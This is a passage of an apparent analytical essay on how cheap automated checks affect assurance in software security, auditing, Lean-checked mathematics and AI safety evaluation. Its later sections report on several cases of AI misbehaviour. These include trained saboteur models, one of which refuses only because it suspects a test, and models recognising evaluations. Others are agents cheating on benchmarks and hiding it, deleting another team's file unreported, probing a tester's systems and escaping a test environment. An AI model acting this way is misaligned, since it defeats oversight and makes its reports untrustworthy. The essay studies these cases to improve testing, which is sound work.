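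AI has also brought curl more contributors. *Daniel's week* of 21 November reports that the project had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and that many of the newcomers used AI. Some submit fixes for publicly reported bugs. Stenberg is pleased but now spends more time reviewing their work. In October, after a steep rise in proposals made with AI, curl limited every contributor to two open proposals at a time.

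AI also adds to the work of fixing flaws by writing new software. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) presents a Linux Foundation report that found AI coding tools increase the number of unfixed flaws and the work of keeping components up to date. So even if AI starts to fix flaws faster than it finds old ones, the total number of unfixed flaws might not fall.

### What repair times could show

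Researchers would have to compare repair times for flaws of the same severity and reachability, because an average for all flaws would be misleading. Suppose a company fixes 100 serious flaws in 40 days each. The next year, AI also finds 900 minor flaws, and the company fixes the serious ones in 10 days each and the minor ones in 90. Its median repair time has risen from 40 days to 90, although serious flaws now stay open for a quarter as long. Researchers would also have to count unfixed flaws, including most of those Anthropic has reported to maintainers, because a median for repaired flaws alone would leave out the slow cases.

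The most useful flaws to track would be serious ones that attackers could reach but are not known to have exploited. If easier discovery raises the duty to fix flaws, repair times for this group should fall, even where no rule sets a deadline. If it mainly gives the same staff more findings to sort through, repair times should rise, probably for exploited flaws too. If repair times depend on the wording of the rules, they should fall at federal agencies and their cloud suppliers from about December 2026, mostly for flaws with a three-day deadline, and stay much the same elsewhere.

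The new directive makes a good natural experiment, since the same flaw in the same product will often affect an agency that has three days to fix it and a private company that has no deadline. Researchers could compare how quickly each fixes it, before and after 7 December. The comparison will get harder if companies start to copy the federal deadlines. In its note, Wiley Rein warns that people may misread the deadlines as a schedule for everyone, and expects agencies to write them into contracts. If enough companies adopt the three-day deadline, a court might eventually treat it as reasonable care, which would be an example of Gibson's feedback.

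In Verizon's baseline figures, 26% of exploited flaws were completely fixed, and the median time to fix them was 43 days. If private companies bring their median back below 32 days in 2027 while the number of findings keeps growing, that would be strong evidence against the view that the volume of findings gets in the way of repairs. If their median passes 50 days while agencies meet the three-day deadline, the wording of the rule will have affected repair times more than the price of scanning did.

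## What auditors and mathematicians ask for once a check covers everything

A security scanner finds only the kinds of flaw it can recognise, so a clean scan doesn't prove that a program has no flaws. But in financial auditing and mathematics, software can sometimes test every entry in a company's ledger against a rule, or every step of a proof against the laws of logic. An institution that still wants more assurance has to ask for something other than wider coverage.

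### From a sample to the whole ledger

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts contain a material misstatement, an error or fraud big enough to matter to investors. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", meaning high confidence but not certainty. Auditors stop short of certainty partly because they have traditionally read only a sample of the records.

Suppose a company makes 5 million ledger entries a year and its auditor reads 300 of them at random. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if a manager has hidden a fraud in 50 entries, the chance that the sample includes any of those is 0.3%. Auditors improve these odds by picking out large or odd-looking entries, but they leave most of the ledger unread.

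Software can compare every sale with the customer's order, the dispatch record and the payment, so the auditor no longer risks drawing an unrepresentative sample. But if 0.2% of 5 million entries don't match, the auditor has 10,000 exceptions to explain. Most will have an innocent explanation, such as a part delivery or a payment booked in the wrong month. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, compared with 75 hours for the old sample.

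The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, amended its standards with this kind of software in mind. It adopted the changes on 12 June 2024 (PCAOB, 2024), and the SEC, the securities regulator that oversees it, approved them in August (*Order Granting Approval of Amendments*, 2024). According to the Federal Register, the changes apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The first full years they cover end in mid-December 2026 at the earliest, so it is too soon to know whether they have improved audits.

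Under the amended AS 2301, an auditor who uses criteria to pick out items has to investigate them and determine whether they point, individually or together, to misstatements or weak controls. An auditor can't simply file the 10,000 exceptions. But the standard sets no limit on the number of exceptions and no error rate for the software. If 7,000 of them look like part deliveries, the auditor might check that explanation on a sample, which would only move sampling to a later stage. The auditor could also ignore mismatches under $500 and cut the list to, say, 400. The software would still have tested every entry, but a person would read about as many as before, though the entries would be better chosen provided the fraud isn't in small amounts.

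The amendments also address data quality, because testing every item in a file is no use if the file has been doctored. They stress controls over information technology. A new paragraph (AS 1105.10A) covers electronic records that a company received from outsiders, such as a bank, and passed on to its auditor. In 2025, the PCAOB issued a separate policy statement on implementing that paragraph.

None of this requires auditors to test the whole ledger, and they still decide how much of it to cover. The regulator said in the Federal Register (2024) that the amendments were meant to make auditors who use the software less likely to sign an opinion without enough good evidence. The amendments therefore protect the existing standard from careless use of the software.

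### Do the tools make audits better?

The Financial Reporting Council's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how Britain's six largest audit firms approve automated tools, and found that the firms did "no formal monitoring" to quantify the tools' effect on audit quality. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) describes one such tool at KPMG, which scores millions of entries and flags anomalies.

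This fits Power's account of auditing, in which a check can reassure people whether or not anyone learns from it. But it doesn't show that the tools are useless. The review left out generative AI, and according to a report reposted by caalley, the firms had begun to modernise their oversight since the review started. The FRC encouraged them to define measures of the tools' effect. A firm could, for example, use both the software and sampling on the same 50 audits and count the misstatements that only the software found.

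An FRC inspection report on KPMG lists a problem with journals, a type of ledger entry, that inspectors had also found in earlier cycles. This suggests that a firm can own a tool that covers everything and still fail to satisfy its inspectors. It doesn't prove that the scoring tool is faulty, since auditors can mishandle journals with good software too.

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) adds a requirement that each audit file document the AI tools used, although the audit firm can keep some of the details centrally. The law firm RPC emphasises in *The risks and rewards of AI* that the audit firm and the partner in charge stay fully responsible for the audit. Another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, reports in a 2026 summary of inspection findings that the regulator is monitoring the use of AI but that formal guidance remains limited.

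A perfect test of the ledger would still leave the hardest questions unanswered. Suppose a customer owes the company $10 million and is close to bankruptcy. The software passes the entry because the invoice, the dispatch record and the ledger agree. The auditor still has to judge whether the customer will pay, and matching records can't answer that. Matching also can't reveal a debt that nobody recorded, or a fake sale for which somebody forged all the documents.

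### What Lean guarantees

Mathematicians have a much stronger complete check. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write out a theorem and its proof. A part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before it. Human referees rarely check every line of a long paper, so ordinary peer review is somewhat like an auditor's sample.

Until recently, formal checking took far too much work for most papers. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At 13 million lines, it was about 26 times as long as the Kepler proof. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026)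 gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their results.

A complete check can find problems that expert readers missed. The classification of finite simple groups is one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About a hundred people wrote it over several decades, in thousands of journal pages. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, checked it with 43.1 million lines of code. They found an issue in one published argument and had to take another route.

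Lean checks a proof of whatever statement somebody typed in, which may not be the statement they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

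Somebody would find that mistake when they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and accidentally adds the condition that the number is odd. Lean will accept a very short proof, because no number is both even and odd and the theorem therefore covers no cases.

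A Lean expert can usually spot such errors by reading the statement, but some statements are very long. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library. About 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial for the classification. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional cases, called the sporadic groups. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it.

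That still saves a great deal of reading, because a person has to read only about one line for every 7,700 in the project. Running the check can take a powerful computer, though. Buzzard's own ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to provide one with 96 processor cores. Lean has also had a bug that affected its soundness, so the checker itself needs some upkeep.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

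On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. According to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code.

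The single error is weak evidence for Lean, because it would have had a 55% chance of falling among the papers without code even if errors had nothing to do with Lean. The way Lean works is much better evidence, since the kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign. OpenAI also warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

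Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper is about Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that the code covers the main result. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard reported that people had still not done this systematically, though he saw no reason to expect failures.

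So a company that can formalise proofs easily still released more than half of its papers without doing so. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard later that month, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof should "supplement existing mathematical practice", not that Lean should be compulsory. Some prominent Lean users are wary of haste. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think that a badly run attempt to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

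Mathematicians cared more about understanding. Before the release, an advisory group had surveyed the profession and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), restate a long-standing norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. With AI, someone can now publish a correct proof without being able to do any of these things.

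### Five papers and a video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science whose papers consist largely of proofs, has turned this norm into rules for its 2027 edition. The previous two editions each drew about 800 papers. The committee of 99 researchers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee worries that it could not discuss so many papers properly, that more of them would be mediocre, and that speakers might be unable to answer basic questions about their own work.

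| Rule | The committee's reason |
|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | Keeps the volume low enough for meaningful discussion |
| Named authors | They should stand behind their work, and it is easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest |
| Public submissions | Authors should send finished papers, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality |
| A video of 20 to 30 minutes by an author | Makes sure that the authors understand the result and can present it |
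| Anyone may use AI, with disclosure | AI can help reviewers validate proofs and check earlier work, but should not replace their judgement |

The rules do not require a proof in Lean. The year before, STOC's *Experimental Program* had offered authors an AI tool that looked for technical mistakes before they submitted, but the committee's new demands concern exposition. Under the STOC call for papers, clear exposition will carry "substantial weight", and the committee may reject an opaque paper without a full review.

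STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone, "with no consideration of the technical merits". A paper with a correct, machine-checked proof of an important theorem could therefore be rejected because its author can't explain it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, though, and the committee describes the paper as the main thing it evaluates.

Software can confirm that the ledger matches the invoices, but auditors still have to judge whether the customer will pay. It can likewise confirm that a proof follows from the definitions, but mathematicians have to judge whether the definitions are right. In both fields, a named person also has to answer for the result. STOC required authors to show something they hadn't had to show before, whereas the audit regulators mostly reminded auditors of duties they already had.

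### Rationing or a higher standard?

A sceptic would say that the STOC committee is just short of time. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, says the changes seem designed mainly to limit a deluge of AI-generated papers. It adds that the cap might hurt students with an active adviser and that judging by video could hurt non-native English speakers.

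The sceptic is right about the cap, which requires no further evidence about any paper. It also did little to limit submissions. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number and above the committee's range.

The video is harder to classify because it serves two purposes. Making one takes time, which discourages people who would otherwise submit whatever a chatbot gave them, and the result provides evidence that the author understands the work. If reviewers never watch the videos, they serve only the first purpose. Having three people watch each video would take each committee member about 21 hours, so many may well go unwatched.

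Even if reviewers watch the video, requiring it may not raise the standard. Authors were always supposed to understand their proofs, and nobody asked for a video because finding a hard proof was good evidence of understanding it. AI has weakened that evidence. Suppose 98% of authors with a correct paper used to understand it and only 70% do now. If reviewers use the video to catch 80% of those who don't, and wrongly reject 5% of those who do, about 92% of the remaining authors understand their papers, which is still below the original 98% despite the new requirement.

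The committee could find out what the video does by asking reviewers to grade each paper before and after watching. If the grades rarely change, the rule works mainly by deterring authors. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, so it can also count how many authors gave up at that point. The committee's motive would be clearer if submissions ever fell back to 800, because it would no longer need to ration its time and would keep the rule only if it wanted proof of understanding. The Harvard mathematicians, at least, seem prepared to spend more time, since they accept that many of their proposed changes, including new ways of reviewing and hiring, "may temporarily place greater burdens on faculty".

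The same test applies to an auditor who ignores mismatches under $500. If the firm would lower that limit once it had more staff, it chose the limit to save time. If it would keep the limit because smaller errors could not add up to a material misstatement, the limit is part of its standard of evidence.

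## What automated red-teaming and evaluation can establish

Lean can check a whole proof because a proof has a fixed number of steps. Nobody can list every situation an AI model will meet after its release, so developers test it in a sample of situations and infer how it will behave in the rest. AI has made it easier to test large samples, because one model can now invent a situation, put another model in it and grade its behavior.

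### One audit, step by step

Petri is an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, looking for tendencies such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model will hide a mistake it has made in a company's accounts. They describe the situation in a short instruction called a seed. A model called the auditor turns the seed into a scenario by inventing the company, writing the tested model's instructions and playing the employee who asks for help. If the tested model tries to open a spreadsheet, the auditor makes up the contents. The two models exchange messages until the auditor ends the conversation or runs out of turns. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for deception and other behaviour. A researcher reads some of the transcripts,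 typically those with the worst scores.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a run in which two auditors each used 181 seeds once. For each tested model, this produced 362 transcripts, and three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such audit, limited to 30 turns, cost between $0.83 and $1.53, not counting the judge, so 362 of them would cost roughly $300 to $550. Anthropic says researchers can test a hypothesis about a model "in minutes", whereas building the same test by hand takes substantial engineering work.

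In a related tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the scenarios too. The researchers needed only a few days to design and generate tests for four kinds of behaviour, which they ran on 16 models. They also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.86 with the researchers' own, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the second best's had 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the best judge's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also refined the instructions by studying these two judges' mistakes, which probably improved both results.

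### What people and software each missed

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether an audit like this would catch a model working against the company. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless models and used Petri to produce about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to pick out the saboteurs.

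Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. The researcher identified all five models correctly by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for bad behaviour. The judge had flagged the sabotage in almost every transcript where it occurred, but the software obscured this evidence when it combined thousands of results. If 10 transcripts out of 2,100 score 9 instead of 2, for example, the average rises by only 0.03. The harmless models also misbehaved in minor ways, which made the difference even harder to see.

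The researcher also missed some evidence during the two hours, including that one saboteur would state its plan outright when given the start of a sentence to continue instead of a question to answer. But a person would have struggled without the software, because some of the saboteurs committed flagrant sabotage in fewer than 1% of ordinary coding conversations with customers. Someone who read 100 of those conversations at random might well have seen no flagrant sabotage.

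Software can also find faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues say in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this before release. However, they ran the audit after release, and this example is only one fairly common fault.

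People and software together did well against saboteurs that did not try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues say future work should try models that hide their aims or notice when they are being tested. There is no reason to expect the same success with those models.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and the model passes all of them. The tests are independent, and they are representative of how people will use the model. If the model's true failure rate were 0.03%, its chance of passing every test would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%, and with any higher rate the chance would be smaller still. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tests.)

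A developer whose model passes 10,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as 0.03%, which would mean 3,000 failures if people use the model 10 million times. The actual number could be much lower, but ruling out more than 300 failures would take 100,000 clean tests. Ruling out more than one would take 30 million, which would cost $30 million at a dollar each.

Tests that closely resemble each other provide much less evidence than independent ones. One set of tests in the Bloom study had 50 scenarios, but a model had invented only 10 of them and then written four variations on each. Gupta and colleagues found that some scenarios produced the bad behaviour almost every time and others almost never did. A model being tested that passes one version of a scenario will probably pass the other four, so those passes add little information. If all 50 passes were independent,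 the highest plausible failure rate would be 5.8%. If the five versions of each scenario always gave the same result, there would in effect be only 10 tests, and the highest plausible rate would be 26%.

Statisticians have an approximate formula for the cases in between:

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

An evaluation might run 10,000 tests by using 100 versions of each of 100 scenarios. If the correlation between the results of two versions of the same scenario is 0.5, those tests provide about as much information as 198 independent tests.

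| Tests passed with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 181 independent tests | 1.6% | about 160,000 |
| 10,000 independent tests | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 independent tests | 0.003% | 300 |
| 10,000 tests: 100 scenarios, 100 versions each, r = 0.5 | 1.5% | about 150,000 |
| 10,000 tests: 10 scenarios, versions always agree | 26% | 2.6 million |

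A law or company policy that only required 10,000 tests could therefore get anything from very good evidence to almost none. The Petri run likewise had fewer tests than its 1,086 scores, because having three judges read the same transcript makes the grading more reliable but doesn't add a test.

The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, 10,000 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.0375%, or 3,750 failures in 10 million uses.

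Petri's scenarios don't represent ordinary use, because researchers write the seeds to tempt a model into misbehaving. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute level depends on a "largely arbitrary" mix of scenarios. Passing difficult tests may well be better evidence than passing the same number of easy ones, but nobody can convert the results into a failure rate for everyday use without knowing how often people put the model in similar situations.

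### Models that recognise tests

A test also has to show how a model behaves outside tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify which transcripts came from tests. It flagged 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, and 5.4% of the real conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave models pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use. The models rated the audit as more realistic in 1% to 14% of pairs, whereas random guessing would give 50%. Training may make models more aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that this awareness was 2% in an early version of a model and 20.6% in a late version from the same training run.

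A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. The share of comparisons in which the audit looked more realistic than real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the amount of cheating they measured did not change significantly.

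Ahlqvist and colleagues had more mixed results when they made the auditor revise each message to look more like real use. Measured misbehaviour rose in three models and fell in the fourth, GPT-5.5. This doesn't prove that the models had behaved differently because they recognised the tests, since the revisions also changed what the scenarios tested. For example, blunt harmful requests became subtler, and some models that had refused the blunt requests complied with the subtle ones.

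One transcript from the sabotage experiment shows why the problem still matters. An employee in the scenario demanded that a saboteur release another model without permission. In its written reasoning, the saboteur considered that this might be a test and that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. A judge that saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. This was a single conversation with a model that researchers had trained to be a saboteur, so it can't show how common such reasoning is.

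The revisions for realism raised the price of an audit to between $19 and $34, which is still affordable at about $7,000 to $12,000 for 362 audits. Even with the revisions, the models judged the audit more realistic in only 6% to 26% of pairs. A realistic scenario can also fail as a test. When Anthropic made Petri's temptations less obvious, some models did not detect them, so the test could not show whether those models would misbehave.

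### Graders, leaked answers and convenient scenarios

A judge that agrees with people on 40 typical transcripts may still miss a failure that happens once in 10,000. It may also refuse to grade some transcripts. When Ahlqvist and colleagues asked two judges to rate the auditor's behavior in 893 transcripts, Claude Opus 5 refused 126, mostly about hacking or weapons, including chemical and biological ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused nine. A developer who dropped every transcript that a judge refused would lose many of the ones that matter most.

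Models can also get a high score without doing the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity problems. Under normal instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Finding a published answer, for instance, counted as cheating. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the cheating but did not end it. Inflated scores make a model look better at hacking than it is, which errs on the side of caution if the test is for whether the model is dangerous. The same error would be much worse in a test of whether a model can be trusted to do safety research.

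How much cheating reviewers find depends on how they look for it. According to Kouremetis, an earlier NIST review found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from the same benchmark. NIST's reviewers confirmed each case by hand, which guards against false alarms, but NIST warned that its software could have missed other cases. The two reviews also covered different models, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in how often the models cheated.

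Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the same difficulty. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked in the institute's own hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat. A Chinese news report on the findings, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. AISI treats its figures as minimums because its monitoring software misses some cases. Asking the models didn't help much, since they did not consistently admit what they had done.

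Developers can overfit to a test even if the model doesn't cheat. Petri's seeds are public, so they could end up in training data. A developer can also cheaply audit 50 versions of a model and release the one with the best score. The published score would then be weaker evidence than it looks, like that of the manufacturer who retries a test until the product passes. Bloom writes new scenarios for each run, which reduces the first problem but doesn't stop a developer from choosing the version with the best score.

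Automated tests also tend to cover whatever is easy to simulate. Anthropic advises people who write seeds to think of as many ideas as possible, then drop those that seem unlikely to produce an informative result. This is sensible, but it favours faults that show up in a single conversation over those that develop during, say, months of work. Ahlqvist and colleagues dropped 32 of the 181 seeds for practical reasons, including some that triggered content filters. The scenarios also depend on which model writes them. When Gupta and colleagues had models write political questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model.

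Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well public conversations predict how often newer models fail in real use. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024, had newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The estimates were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. But for six kinds of failure associated with agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Few people used chatbots as agents when WildChat was collected.

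Sheahan and Carroll also found that WildChat ranked 11 models from several companies almost exactly as Petri did, with a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising, because Petri's scenarios are about high-stakes deception and sabotage, while 3% of the WildChat sample was just a user saying hello. Perhaps a model that behaves well in small matters also behaves well in large ones, or perhaps Petri's averages mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making up facts. They don't know which is right, but the sabotage experiment supports the second explanation, since the averages there missed two of the three saboteurs.

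### Gray Swan's tracker

Cheap testing makes it practical to give many companies' models the same test. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results from its own tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

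A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged across the 25 scenarios. The table uses figures from Gray Swan and from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column shows how many scenarios would produce the same score if the model cheated in every run of those scenarios and never in the others.

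| Model | Score | Equivalent number of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 12.7 |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15.7 |

The large differences are convincing. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, so its score can't be due to one or two unlucky choices by Gray Swan. The comparison also shows that two models from the same company can score very differently, which a buyer relying on Google's reputation would not have known.

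The order at the top is much less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra would score 0.8% if it cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario and nowhere else. Fable 5.2 would score about 4% if it cheated in every run of one scenario. If Gray Swan had left that scenario out, their order might have been reversed. Repeating each variant five times adds little certainty, because the repeats are near-copies.

The average also gives every kind of cheating the same weight, whether an agent deletes another team's file or takes a harmless shortcut. Small offences may still be a warning sign. InternetUA mentions August research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A score of 0.8% in scenarios designed to catch cheating doesn't mean the model will cheat in 0.8% of a company's real tasks. Because the test items are private, outsiders can't judge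 how closely they resemble real work.

Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons measure how often a model's safeguards fail on a single attempt. For chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Someone determined to misuse a model will try more than once. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may block the user long before the fiftieth, so these estimates only illustrate how much a single-attempt score can leave out.

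### Costs that stay high

Audits get expensive when the tasks are long. Ahlqvist and colleagues raised the limit on an audit from 30 turns to 235 and required the auditor to use all of them. By their figures, each audit then cost about $28 to $47, 20 to 30 times as much as before. A real coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times, and the result of each action can depend on files and websites outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues found that another model could imitate those results convincingly. But it needed a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of earlier results and limited access to the real services, and few outside testers could get all three.

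Somebody also has to build a secure place to run the tests. AISI once made a hacking problem unsolvable by mistake, and the tested model responded by trying to reach the institute's own systems through the internet. Nothing leaked, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against weaker security. In July, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test.

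Expert readers will probably remain expensive too. Gupta and colleagues found that their judge and the human graders rarely disagreed strongly, but some of the disagreements concerned highly technical transcripts. If a model gives advice on handling a virus, it may take a virologist to tell whether the advice would work. AISI still reads transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and says the extra checking for cheats delays those results.

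Some questions require trials with people. O'Keefe and Frazier's hypothetical law would cover a model that raises a novice's chance of engineering a pathogen by half. Suppose researchers substitute a harmless laboratory task, and 10% of novices succeed at it without the model. The researchers would need about 1,370 people, half of them with access to the model, to reliably detect a rise to 15%. If paying and supervising each person costs $1,000, the trial would cost about $1.4 million, however cheap the model is to run.

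### Would more testing mean fewer failures?

The best evidence so far comes from OpenAI, which can compare its forecasts with what happened after release. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, the rate of some type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and this method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed, got seven right, about the same as chance. So even a large number of difficult tests may be a poor guide to whether a new model will fail more or less often in use.

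For GPT-5.4, the new method was no better overall than assuming that every failure rate would stay the same, although it did better for the rates that changed a lot. It also predicted that the model would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

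A developer could run an experiment to find out whether more testing helps prevent failures as well as predict them. If it tracks 20 types of failure, it could choose 10 at random, run ten times as many automated tests on those before release, and try to fix whatever it finds in all 20. If the additional tests are useful, failure rates in real use should fall further for the chosen 10 than for the other 10. For a failure that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 conversations, reliably detecting that the rate has halved takes about 135,000 conversations with each model. This is feasible, since OpenAI analysed around 1.3 million for its study. The developer would have to repeat the experiment over several releases, because one comparison with only 10 types of failure in each group would provide little evidence.

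A developer should also measure the results after release with something other than the judge it used for testing. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so a fault those graders can't detect would be missing from both the forecast and the measured outcome, and the forecast would look accurate. User complaints, or a random sample of conversations read by people, would help catch such faults.

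Outsiders could do something similar with Gray Swan's scores. Companies that use several of the 20 models in the cheating benchmark could have people check a random sample of each model's finished tasks. If the models with low scores also cheat less at work, the benchmark measures something useful. If a model that scores 0.8% cheats as often on real tasks as one that scores 8.0%, running the benchmark ten times as often would make the scores more precise but no better at predicting cheating at work.

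## Have AI safety requirements risen as testing became cheaper?

A developer can run thousands of cheap tests on a model and still be free to release it after it fails some of them. Rules that AI companies have written for themselves since 2023, and laws that have begun to reinforce them, determine what happens after a failure. Companies and governments have revised these rules repeatedly while automated testing got cheaper.

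### What the companies promised

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar ones within a year. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the idea, explains that the aim was to make developers build protections faster. If a company has declared that a model with certain abilities is unsafe to train without certain protections, its staff have a strong reason to build them in time.

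Anthropic originally tested its models at least every three months, but in October 2024 it extended the interval to six. Anthropic (2026) explains that one round of tests had finished three days late, and that a longer interval would avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (getting a model to show what it can do). That is a reasonable trade, because fewer, better tests can provide more reliable evidence. But the same revision also removed numbers that outsiders could have checked. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped a rule about using 1% of computing power for elicitation and another about keeping a sixfold safety buffer below each danger threshold.

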